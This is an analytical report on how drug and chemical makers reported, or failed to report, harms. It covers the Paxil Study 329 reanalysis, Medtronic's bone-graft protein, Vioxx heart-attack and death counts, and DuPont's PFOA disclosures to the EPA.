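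GlaxoSmithKline had approved the team's analysis plan in December 2013, but it denied that the 2001 article was false or misleading and said it reflected the investigators' honestly held views. In *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*, published in the *BMJ*, ten of those investigators (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016) objected that the team had read a nonrandom third of the forms, counted events from a longer period than the original article had, and run no statistical tests on harms. They also said the reviewers knew which drug each patient had taken, but Le Noury and colleagues say they coded blind.

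The selection of forms is a weakness. Eight of the patients were included because they were known to be suicidal, and nobody looked for unlisted events among the 182 patients whose forms were not read. The longer period is easier to defend, since stopping an antidepressant can itself cause harm.

Keller and colleagues also cited an FDA analysis in which Study 329, taken alone, showed no significant increase in suicidality. The confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.42 to 33.21, which is about what four cases on paroxetine and one on placebo would produce. Chance would produce a split that uneven more than a third of the time. So whether this trial shows a danger depends largely on how a handful of patients are classified. The same FDA analysis pooled trials of similar antidepressants in young people and found roughly twice the risk on the drugs (risk ratio 1.96, confidence interval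 1.28 to 2.98), which makes the recoded result more plausible.

Both sides had interests in the outcome. Le Noury and colleagues declared that Jureidini and his colleague David Healy had worked as experts in lawsuits over paroxetine. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how a writer at a medical communications company drafted the original article from a summary of the sponsor's report. The investigators deny that this was ghostwriting. They argued in *Study 329* (Healy, 2015) that no reanalysis could definitively claim to have got it right. Healy agreed, and said that this was why all trial data should be open.

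GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal attached no notice to the article until September 30, 2025, when it published an expression of concern, which warns readers that an article is under review. Three weeks earlier, a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, had sued the journal's owner and publisher. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) quotes a *BMJ* editor complaining that the notice did not specify the concerns.

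A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd lacked standing, and the journal's review was still open at the time, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* that Murgatroyd has since filed a second suit, asking for a corrective notice instead of a retraction.

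### Medtronic's bone-graft protein

Medtronic sold rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to fuse vertebrae without taking bone from the patient's hip. In 2011 Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner reviewed 13 company-sponsored articles covering 780 patients who had received the protein. The articles attributed no adverse events to it. They estimated from FDA documents and other data that the true rate of adverse events was 10% to 50%, depending on the type of operation.

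Medtronic responded by paying Yale about $2.5 million to arrange an independent assessment. Yale gave the participant data from 17 trials to one team in the United States and one in Britain. Neither team saw the other's methods or findings until both had published in 2013.

The two teams got similar figures for most benefits and harms but drew different conclusions. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* explains that one team combined all the trials it included and found a small but statistically significant benefit. The other focused on analysing each surgical approach separately and found no advantage over a bone graft. Dividing the trials leaves fewer patients in each comparison, which makes a small benefit harder to detect. The American team also found more cancers two years after surgery among patients who had received the protein, though the numbers were low.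 The British team found an increase that could have been due to chance.

Neither assessment supported the early articles' portrayal of the product as nearly harmless. The American team, Fu and colleagues, concluded that those articles had misrepresented the protein's benefits and harms through selective reporting. The remaining disagreement between the two teams was much narrower, and readers could trace it to a choice of method. If only one team had analysed the data, readers could not have known how much that choice mattered.

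Medtronic's cooperation made this much faster than the work on Study 329, which took years of negotiation for access, months of analysis and another year to publish, according to Healy. But Medtronic acted only after a public scandal, so the case does not show what companies do when nobody is pressing them.

### How often a reanalysis changes the conclusion

Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) searched the medical literature and found 37 reanalyses of randomized trials, only five of them by entirely independent teams. Thirteen of the 37 (35%) reached a different interpretation from the original article. That percentage is probably too high for trials in general, because a reanalysis that merely confirms an earlier result is hard to publish.

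Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided that problem by choosing the trials first. They requested data for 37 trials published in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both required authors to share data. They received data for 17 and reproduced the results of 14, though *The academic impact of Open Science* notes that this took substantial effort and contact with the original investigators. None of the other three reanalyses clearly reversed the original result. The 20 trials for which they did not receive data may have been less reliable.

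Naudet's team mostly tested whether rerunning the reported analysis gave the reported numbers. Study 329 would have passed that test, because its numbers were right and the problems were which outcomes the article emphasized and how the company coded the harms. A low rate of failed reproductions is therefore weak evidence against selective reporting.

*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a more demanding procedure. Researchers reanalyse the data and record the effect size, the p-value and any change to the planned primary outcome. Two researchers who did not run the reanalysis then decide whether the conclusion still holds. They need clinical judgment because a p-value can move from 0.04 to 0.06 without changing what a doctor should do.

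Newer reanalyses of non-trial studies have found more reversals. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* describes reanalyses of 11 joint replacement studies that used a shared surgical database, and the conclusions changed in seven. Researchers who use such a database choose which patients to include and which characteristics to adjust for, usually without a protocol, so the rate of changed conclusions is probably lower for randomized trials.

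Getting the data remains the main obstacle. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading journals. The articles on 334 of them said the data would be shared, but only two data sets were publicly available on a journal's website. Many of the other articles offered data on request or through a repository, so a determined researcher might obtain more. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials published before the medical editors' data-sharing policy with 65 published after it, and found no association between the policy and sharing.

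### Objections to sharing the data

Companies have a duty to protect their patients' privacy, and removing names may not be enough. Someone could recognize a 14-year-old who attempted suicide while attending one of 12 known clinics. A secure environment reduces this risk, but the one used for Study 329 also kept reviewers from reading most of the forms. Admitting several reviewers under the same contract would have added little risk to the patients and made a full review feasible. A regulator can avoid much of the problem because it can demand the records and has its own duty of confidentiality.

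Reanalysts can also be careless, or determined to find fault. Investigators in PACE, a British trial of therapy and exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome, made this complaint about a team that had reanalyzed their data and reported no effect. *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* argues that the critics had no clear plan, left out one of the four treatment groups, and corrected for five or six tests instead of two. The number of tests can change the result, because a p-value of 0.02 is significant after correction for two tests, where the threshold is 0.025, but not after correction for five, where it is 0.01.

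The PACE critics followed an earlier version of the trial's plan, which is often the right place to start a reanalysis. A reanalysis should meet the same standard as the original trial, with a dated plan, blind coding where possible, and published code. Le Noury and colleagues gave GlaxoSmithKline their plan in advance and released a 61-page record of their steps. Excluding everyone with a grievance would leave few volunteers, because people rarely spend years on a trial they have no reason to doubt.

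A regulator could not spend $2.5 million and two years on every product, but it could pay for an independent reanalysis when an approval depends on one or two trials, or when the case records and the summary disagree about a serious harm. A cheaper first step is to draw a random sample of case forms and count the events missing from the developer's lists. Study 329's 93 forms were not a random sample, so nobody can estimate from them how many events the other 182 contain.

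Reanalysing patient data cannot uncover a trial that nobody outside the company knows about. Companies choose which trials to list on the data-sharing platforms, and Vivli's *News & Events* states that each company answers enquiries at its own discretion. By September 2022, researchers had used ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com to ask for 1,791 trials that were not on its list, and the companies had refused 1,034 of them (58%). Because researchers can only request trials they know about, a reanalysis still has to start from a registry or the regulator's own list.

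## Following a harm signal through the record: the Vioxx case

Reanalysing patient data can show that a developer undercounted a harm, but not when the developer first noticed the harm or whom it told. Answering those questions takes a timeline, and lawsuits over the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) made enough of Merck's internal documents public to build one.

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers. Vioxx mainly blocks COX-2. But COX-2 may help the body make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and keeps platelets from clumping, so scientists had reason to worry about heart attacks before the drug went on sale.

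| Date | What Merck knew | What the FDA had | What doctors could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 1999 (approval) | Vioxx lowers a marker of prostacyclin in urine | Data from that study | The published study |
| July 2000 | 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen in the VIGOR trial | All 20, at some point in 2000, according to Merck | News releases about the trial |
| November 2000 | No change | No change | The VIGOR article, based on 17 heart attacks against 4 |
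| February 2001 | No change | Two internal reviews of heart risks | The updated VIGOR figures, in FDA documents |
| April 2001 | 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo in two Alzheimer's trials | Not this analysis | Nothing on these deaths |
| July 2001 | No change | A different count, 29 deaths against 17 | Nothing on these deaths |
| April 2002 | No change | No change | A new precaution about heart risks on the label |
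| 2003 | Final deaths in both Alzheimer's trials | Deaths counted by intention to treat | Nothing on these deaths |
| 2004, before withdrawal | No change | No change | An article on the smaller Alzheimer's trial, with 9 deaths against 2 |
| September 2004 | About twice the risk of clots on Vioxx as on placebo in the APPROVe trial | The APPROVe result | Merck's announcement of the withdrawal on September 30 |

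Even the first row is in dispute. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a *BMJ* article by Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, drew a response from Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer, who pointed out that the company had published the prostacyclin study and sent it to the FDA before approval. Krumholz and his colleagues replied that Merck's submission left out the outside scientists' conclusion that COX-2 plays a major role in making prostacyclin in blood vessels. They also quoted a 1999 FDA review in which clotting problems seemed more frequent on Vioxx than on placebo in six-week studies. The reviewers thought the studies were too small and short to settle the matter.

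### Heart attacks in VIGOR

Merck ran VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and compared 50 mg of Vioxx a day with 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of the class of drugs that includes Vioxx, reports that Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel damage. But patients on Vioxx had about four more heart attacks per 1,000 patients than those on naproxen.

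VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could mean that Vioxx caused them or that naproxen prevented them. The article presented it only as a reduction in risk with naproxen. That was biologically plausible, since naproxen, like aspirin, keeps platelets from clumping, but the size of the difference made it much less so. For Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, or 40% at the lower end of the confidence interval. When researchers pooled 11 observational studies in 2004, they found that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 25%. Most of those studies came out after the VIGOR article, so nobody could have ruled out the naproxen explanation in 2000, but the article should have given both explanations.

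The article also left out three heart attacks, all on Vioxx. Merck stopped counting cardiovascular events on February 10, 2000, but went on counting stomach and bowel events until March 9. The three heart attacks came after the earlier date. In December 2005 the NEJM published a notice by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), *Expression of Concern*, with the figures both ways:

| Patients | Heart attacks in the article (Vioxx, naproxen) | Relative risk | With the three later ones | Relative risk |
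|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17, 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20, 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Those who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts | 8, 0 | Not calculable | 8, 0 | Not calculable |
| All others | 9, 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12, 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The overall result barely changes. At the earlier rate, two or three more heart attacks on Vioxx would be expected in the extra month, so the cut-off did not hide a sudden surge. The cut-off made more difference in the last row. The article had suggested that the danger was in the small group who should have been taking aspirin, which would have let doctors prescribe Vioxx to everyone else without much concern. Twelve heart attacks against four make that look riskier, although even this difference could be due to chance.

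Curfman and colleagues objected mainly that at least two of the authors had known of the three heart attacks more than four months before publication, as an internal memo dated July 5, 2000 showed. According to CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, the memo also listed 47 clotting events of all kinds on Vioxx and 20 on naproxen. Leaving these out was a larger omission than the three heart attacks, because they would have more than doubled the number of events readers could use to judge the risk. The editors added that someone had deleted some of the cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

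The authors from outside Merck refused to correct the article, arguing that they had followed a preset cut-off date and that changing the rules after seeing the results would have been improper. One of them, Thomas Schnitzer, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same, and that the deleted table had contained no data. He also pointed out that the extra events had been public since February 2001, so the journal had waited almost five years to object. The editors said they had known of the three heart attacks since 2001 but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them.

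The authors did not agree on who had chosen the date. Claire Bombardier, who led the trial, told CMAJ that Merck had set it before the events occurred, so that outside experts would have time to confirm each case. Schnitzer attributed it to the trial's safety monitoring board, which watched the results as they accumulated. A dated document could settle who chose it and when, but the authors would still need to justify counting harms for a shorter period than benefits. If the experts needed more time, the authors could have kept the planned analysis and added a sentence reporting the later heart attacks. Curfman told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that the authors should have sent the journal an update.

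Schnitzer said that the outside investigators did not learn of the extra events until six months after publication. Their names on the article therefore gave readers less protection than they seemed to. The same was true of ADVANTAGE, another comparison with naproxen, whose 2003 article omitted some of the deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes Jeffrey Lisse, first author of the ADVANTAGE article, as saying that Merck wrote the initial paper and that he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me".

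Doctors who read only the VIGOR article would not have seen the later figures. In May 2001 Merck issued a press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx", which the FDA later criticized in a warning letter. According to a news account on the site of Beasley Allen, a law firm, Merck sent doctors who asked for more information that summer a reprint of the VIGOR article and a four-page letter, which gave the updated rate of 0.5% on its last page.

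### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. Study 078 enrolled 1,457 older people with mild memory problems, and study 091 enrolled 692 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's. Vioxx did not help in either trial.

Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, compared Merck's internal death counts with the counts the company sent to the FDA. Kronmal had obtained the documents as a paid expert for people suing Merck, but the article used only documents that had become public.

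The counts depended on which deaths Merck included. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps counting patients after they stop taking the drug, whereas an on-treatment analysis drops them soon afterward, here 14 days after their last dose. If someone on Vioxx developed heart trouble, stopped the drug and died a month later, only the intention-to-treat analysis would count the death. An on-treatment analysis makes it easier to detect a harm that occurs only while people take a drug, because it leaves out the months after they stop. But the plan for the Alzheimer's trials called for an intention-to-treat analysis.

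On April 8, 2001, a Merck statistician counted the deaths that way and found that the risk of death was about three times as high on Vioxx as on placebo. In the safety report it sent to the FDA in July, Merck concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk. For study 078, Merck counted only deaths on treatment, which left out six deaths on Vioxx and none on placebo. But for study 091, it included deaths in the three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo.

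Recalculating from the published counts shows how much the choice mattered:

| Count | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to treat in both trials (internal, April 2001) | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.86 (1.49 to 5.49) |
| On treatment in both trials | 24 of 1,067 | 11 of 1,075 | 2.20 (1.08 to 4.47) |
| Mixed methods (sent to the FDA, July 2001) | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 1.72 (0.95 to 3.11) |

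The internal count and the count submitted to the FDA each include 46 deaths, though not the same 46. The internal count has 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo, while the submitted count has 29 and 17. If Vioxx made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 12 would occur by chance in about one in 600 trials, and a split at least as uneven as 29 to 17 in about one in ten.

The middle row combines the on-treatment deaths in Merck's 2004 article on study 091 with the on-treatment deaths it reported to the FDA for study 078. Psaty and Kronmal blame the on-treatment method for making the risk look smaller, but that explains only part of the change. If Merck had used the method in both trials, the risk would still have been about double. The longer follow-up in study 091 reduced the difference more. The documents do not show why Merck chose it, and following patients for longer is not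 suspicious in itself. But the report did not clearly explain how Merck counted deaths, and a reader who saw only the total could not have known that the two trials used different rules.

The FDA still noticed the excess deaths in study 091, for which it gave a p-value of 0.026, and on December 5, 2001, it asked whether the people overseeing study 078 knew of them. Merck had reported 14 deaths against 8, which would give a p-value of about 0.29, so the FDA's reviewers had probably recounted the deaths over a different period. Merck answered that the differences were small and consistent with chance. It also disclosed that study 078 had no safety monitoring board, and that the company had not told the ethics committees at the trial's sites because it did not think there was a safety issue.

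Study 078 continued for about two more years, during which 20 more people died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. By the end of both trials, 57 people had died on Vioxx and 29 on placebo. The FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. The 2004 article described the deaths in study 091 as "non-drug related" and called Vioxx "generally well tolerated". Readers could calculate from the article on study 078 that 41 people had died on Vioxx and 20 on placebo, but it appeared in 2005, after the drug was withdrawn.

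Merck called the charge that it had misrepresented the deaths "just plain wrong" and said it had given the FDA complete mortality data, but did not say when. The documents are compatible with its claim about the data, which did reach the agency, but about two years after the internal analysis.

### When the risk became detectable

APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) tested whether Vioxx prevented new bowel polyps in people who had already had them. About 2,600 patients took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo. Those on Vioxx had about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. According to the first report, in 2005, the extra risk began at 18 months, which would have reassured anyone who had taken the drug for a few weeks. In 2006 the NEJM corrected the description of the statistical test, and the journal's consultant concluded that the data did not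 show shorter use to be safe (NEJM Clinician, 2006). Merck had reported the error itself but stood by the original results (The Pharma Letter).

To check whether the risk was visible earlier, researchers have used cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined result each time. In November 2004, a team at the University of Bern published such an analysis in *The Lancet*, covering 18 trials in patients with arthritis or back pain. Before VIGOR, the pooled trials had only 16 heart attacks and showed no sign of a difference. By the end of 2000, there were 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

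That conclusion depends heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 64 heart attacks in the final analysis. In the placebo-controlled trials the relative risk was 1.04, with an interval of 0.34 to 3.12, which is too wide to show whether Vioxx was safe or dangerous. The team found no significant difference in results between comparison drugs, but 64 heart attacks are too few to detect one reliably. *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005) ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?"), a commentary in a Norwegian medical journal, cites the Swedish drug regulator's view that the Bern team had left out relevant data. The regulator also held that no controlled trial before APPROVe had shown a difference from placebo.

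In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only placebo-controlled trials, 30 of them with 20,152 patients. They had access to individual patient data through the lawsuits. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials, with 36% of the patients studied before APPROVe, had never been published. The team counted any death or clotting event recorded by an investigator:

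| Data available by | Risk on Vioxx relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

Merck's spokesman, Ron Rogers, set out the company's objections in a letter to the Irish Times, *Nothing is more important than patient safety*. He complained that the team had ignored the verdicts of the experts who checked each event, and had counted electrocutions, infections and injuries. He also objected that it had counted events that occurred long after patients stopped taking the drug, and that its members were paid consultants to people suing Merck. Before APPROVe, the company's own pooled analyses of confirmed clotting events had shown no increase over placebo.

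The electrocutions are a poor explanation for the result, because deaths unrelated to the drug should occur about equally often in both groups, which pulls the ratio toward 1 and makes a real risk harder to see. The choice of outcome is a more serious objection. Merck analyzed confirmed clots, while Ross and colleagues analyzed clots or death from any cause, so both could be right. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm, and a p-value of 0.05 in June 2001 would have been weak grounds for withdrawing a drug.

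The early evidence would still have justified a warning or a large placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risks. By the spring of 2002 the evidence was stronger. Doctors' routine records would not have given an earlier answer. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a study of British patients, found a significant association only after the drug had been on the market for three years.

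### Merck's defence and the settlements

Merck's best defense is that it kept studying the drug and that regulators had most of the evidence. The company ran about 60 trials with some 10,000 patients before approval, set up a panel of outside experts to judge cardiovascular events without knowing who had taken Vioxx, and presented the later VIGOR events at a public FDA meeting in February 2001. The FDA could have demanded more but required only label precautions, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. When a placebo-controlled trial showed a clear risk, Merck withdrew the drug within a week.

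Merck's board also commissioned an investigation by John Martin, a former federal judge. His 2006 report cleared management of knowingly putting patients at risk. Martin had access to company records and staff that outsiders lacked, which gives his findings some weight, but the company chose and paid him. Even if executives sincerely believed in the drug, the FDA and doctors did not have the April 2001 analysis.

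The courts did not settle the argument either. By early 2007 Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases that juries had decided, according to Mayer. Each plaintiff had to show that Vioxx had caused a particular person's injury, which is hard to prove for something as common as a heart attack. Later that year Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the injury claims, without admitting fault. The settlement did not establish that Vioxx had injured any given claimant or that Merck had hidden the risk. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million in criminal and civil penalties and plead guilty to a misdemeanor for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use. The civil penalties also covered allegations that Merck had made misleading statements about heart safety, which it did not admit.

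### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask for the date of every serious adverse event up to the last contact with each patient, including any after a cut-off. The reviewer can then count harms over the same period as benefits, and move the cut-off by a month to see whether the conclusion changes. The developer should also produce the document that set the cut-off and say who knew the results at the time.

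For deaths and other serious harms, the submission should give both an intention-to-treat and an on-treatment count, and any total that combines trials should use the same counting rule for each. Psaty and Kronmal recommend collecting and analysing all safety data by intention to treat, even when the protocol specifies an on-treatment analysis. A reviewer can start with the patients who stopped treatment early, since the two counts differ only in how they treat events after that point.

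Pooled results need updating whenever a trial of the drug ends, including trials for other diseases, because the Alzheimer's and polyp trials provided evidence that the arthritis trials could not. Before the first update, the regulator should fix the outcome, the comparison groups and the level of risk that triggers a warning. Otherwise the developer and its critics can each pick the analysis that best supports their position. The threshold for warning doctors can be lower than the one for withdrawing the drug, since an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than delaying a necessary warning for several years.

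## The duty to report substantial risks: DuPont and PFOA

Merck had to test Vioxx in thousands of patients before it could sell the drug, whereas companies that make industrial chemicals in the United States often do not have to run any tests. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it starts making a new chemical and to submit the safety data it has, but does not prescribe a minimum set of tests.

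Older chemicals received even less scrutiny. In 1994 GAO, the office that investigates federal programs for Congress, counted about 72,000 chemicals on EPA's list, of which 62,000 were in use before the agency began its reviews. EPA could require companies to test them, but GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) reports that the agency had received results for only 22 chemicals since 1976. Congress has since made it easier for EPA to order tests, but the agency still relies heavily on what companies happen to learn while they make and sell a product.

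### What Section 8(e) requires

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They don't have to report if they know that the agency is already adequately informed. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, companies have submitted more than 20,000 such reports since 1977.

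The law does not define its key terms, but EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) explains how the agency interprets them. Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The company may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. Cancer, birth defects and death are so serious that the extent of exposure matters little, and it is enough that the chemical is on the market. Most environmental effects also require potential for significant exposure.

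The evidence must reliably link the effect to the chemical, but it need not be conclusive, and EPA tells companies not to wait until it is. Companies may have to report even preliminary results from an unfinished study.

A company has 30 calendar days to report, up from 15 working days before 2003, but must report emergencies such as dangerous spills immediately by telephone. The 30 days begin when any employee capable of understanding the information's significance obtains it, so a company cannot gain time by keeping a result from its executives. Those employees are also personally responsible for reporting, unless the company has set up a procedure for them to report internally and tells them in writing what it decided.

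### Deciding whether to report a rat study

Suppose a company sells a solvent and tests it on pregnant rats, with 20 litters in each group. One litter in the untreated group has malformed pups, compared with two at the low dose and five at the high dose. If the solvent were harmless, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the untreated and high-dose groups about 18% of the time. The mothers on the high dose also lost weight, which can itself harm a fetus. The company's toxicologist wants to repeat the study, which would take six months.

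Birth defects are on EPA's list of serious effects, so the company cannot withhold the study on the grounds that few people handle the solvent. It has to decide whether the study reliably links the malformations to the solvent. The increase in malformations with dose suggests that it does. The mothers' weight loss is a weak reason not to report, because the solvent may have caused that too. EPA's guidance sets no significance level, so a p-value of 0.18 does not by itself exempt the company from reporting, although it would be too high for a journal. The company would have to report before the repeat study finished, even though that study might settle the matter.

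The company should also check what EPA already knows. It might not have to report if a published rat study had already found the same malformations at a similar dose. A rabbit study probably would not be enough, because EPA treats a result as confirming a known effect only if details such as species, dose, route of exposure and severity match.

On this reading, the company should report the study within 30 days and explain its doubts in the notice. EPA estimates that a first report takes an average of 27 hours to prepare. But a manager who fears lawsuits could decide that five litters do not reliably show anything and not report the study. Nobody outside the company could review that decision, because nobody outside would know about it.

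### Blood and water at Washington Works

From 1951, DuPont used PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), also called C8, to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. It bought the chemical from 3M. In March 1981, 3M warned DuPont that some rat pups in a PFOA study appeared to have damaged eye lenses. Later studies could not reproduce the defect.

By May 1981 DuPont had blood test results for eight pregnant workers. One had 78 parts per billion (ppb) of PFOA in her blood. Her baby, born that April, was recorded as normal, but the umbilical cord blood contained 55 ppb, which showed that PFOA had passed from mother to fetus. EPA later put the average in the general population at about 5 ppb. In December 1981, a DuPont memo discussed a question from a mother whose child had 400 ppb in its blood, about whether a baby's liver was more easily damaged than an adult's. The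 memo also included the question of whether 3M's studies had shown any malformations besides the eye defects.

In March 1982 DuPont told EPA that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats, but it did not mention the cord blood result. It left the result out again in 1997, when EPA asked, under the plant's waste permit, for all "known toxicological information" on PFOA. This account comes from *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by EPA's head of enforcement with the agency's complaints attached. The complaints present EPA's side, but they cite DuPont's documents by date.

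DuPont had also been testing drinking water near the plant:

| Date | Sample | PFOA (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Little Hocking, Ohio | 0.8 |
| June 1984 | Lubeck, West Virginia | 1.5 |
| March 1987 | Taps at two Lubeck businesses | 1.9 and 1.9 |
| May and November 1988 | Lubeck home tap | 2.2 and 1.4 |
| May 1989 | Lubeck home tap | 0.7 |
| May 1991 | Lubeck home taps | 3.8 and 3.8 |
| June 1991 | New Lubeck well, 2.7 miles from the plant | 2.4 |
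| August 1991 | Lubeck home tap | 3.9 |

On June 6, 1991, DuPont set its own guideline for PFOA in drinking water at 1 ppb, a level it expected to be harmless to people exposed continuously. Most earlier readings had been above that level, as were the two later ones.

Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over the contaminated water, obtained the blood and water results when the company handed over documents in the fall of 2000. DuPont still had not sent them to EPA when Bilott did so on March 6, 2001, nearly 20 years after the cord-blood test.

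EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004 over the blood result, the water tests and the incomplete 1997 answer. It filed a second that December, after Bilott sent it blood tests from 12 local residents that DuPont had not reported. During settlement talks, DuPont gave the agency 41 boxes of documents. EPA had already seen most of the contents, but it found three rat studies from 1997 that it said DuPont should have reported.

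### Whether DuPont had to report

DuPont argued that the human result merely confirmed similar animal data it had already given EPA, and that the result was not conclusive evidence of a substantial risk. This argument has some merit, because the company had one cord-blood sample from a healthy baby, and a chemical can cross the placenta without injuring the fetus.

But DuPont had the human result about ten months before it sent EPA the rat data, so EPA did not yet have those data for the human result to confirm. In its *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978), EPA had already told companies not to wait for conclusive evidence. 3M's warning about rat pups gave DuPont good reason to think that PFOA in a human fetus was important. The rat finding later proved unreliable, but DuPont could not have known that in 1981.

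DuPont had a stronger case on the water. In January 2000, a DuPont lawyer wrote to General Electric that DuPont had considered whether it had to report PFOA in the environment and decided it did not. She noted that 3M had sent EPA toxicity studies and that DuPont had already reported PFOA in the Ohio River, in groundwater under a waste site and in Lubeck's wells.

DuPont did tell EPA's waste program in 1990, in one sentence of a waste plan, that Lubeck's wells contained PFOA and that it was buying them. The sentence appeared in a passage about past releases, which suggested that the problem was over. DuPont did not tell the agency when it found PFOA in the new wells, or when levels in home tap water reached nearly four times the company's guideline. Such a brief disclosure can give a company grounds to claim that EPA already knows about a risk, even though no one at the agency has enough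 information to act.

EPA also weakened its own case. On June 20, 1991, two weeks after DuPont set its guideline, the agency suspended its instructions on when to report contamination, and it did not finish replacing them until 2003. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* states that the duty to report is binding and the guidance is not, so the duty remained in force during the suspension, but companies had less help interpreting it. The judge in the case said she had "great difficulty making sense" of EPA's agreements with DuPont from that period, and Nakayama conceded that the agency might have recovered nothing for the water tests.

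DuPont and EPA settled in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, the largest administrative penalty in EPA's history, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The company told ENR, a construction industry magazine, that it had settled "without any admission of liability".

The $10.25 million penalty was also far below the theoretical maximum of $183.8 million for the blood result alone, which assumed a full fine for each of 7,204 days. If the judge had found that the missing result did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's penalty policy would have reduced that maximum to about $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalties could have reduced it to $16.6 million, or ruled out a penalty for the blood result altogether. Even if all of the $10.25 million is counted against the blood result, DuPont paid about $1,400 for each day of delay. According to Nakayama,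 who had reason to present the settlement as a success, companies sent EPA significantly more risk information after the agency filed the case.

### What earlier reporting would have been worth

The residents' lawsuit produced much better evidence on PFOA's effects than EPA had in 2001. Under a settlement that a court approved in February 2005, the residents' lawyers and DuPont jointly chose three epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel. DuPont paid almost $20 million for the panel's health study, according to Legal Newsline, and agreed to provide up to $235 million for medical monitoring if the panel found a "probable link" between PFOA and a disease. The settlement defined a probable link as one that more likely than not existed among the people it covered, a lower standard than scientists usually require.

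Residents had an average of 83 micrograms of PFOA per liter of blood (roughly 83 ppb), compared with 2 to 5 in the general population, according to the Vermont Department of Health. The panel compared disease rates among people with different levels of exposure. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) reported a probable link to testicular and kidney cancer but not to the other cancers it considered. The panel also found probable links to pregnancy-induced high blood pressure, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. It did not report one for birth defects, which 3M's rat study had raised as a possibility.

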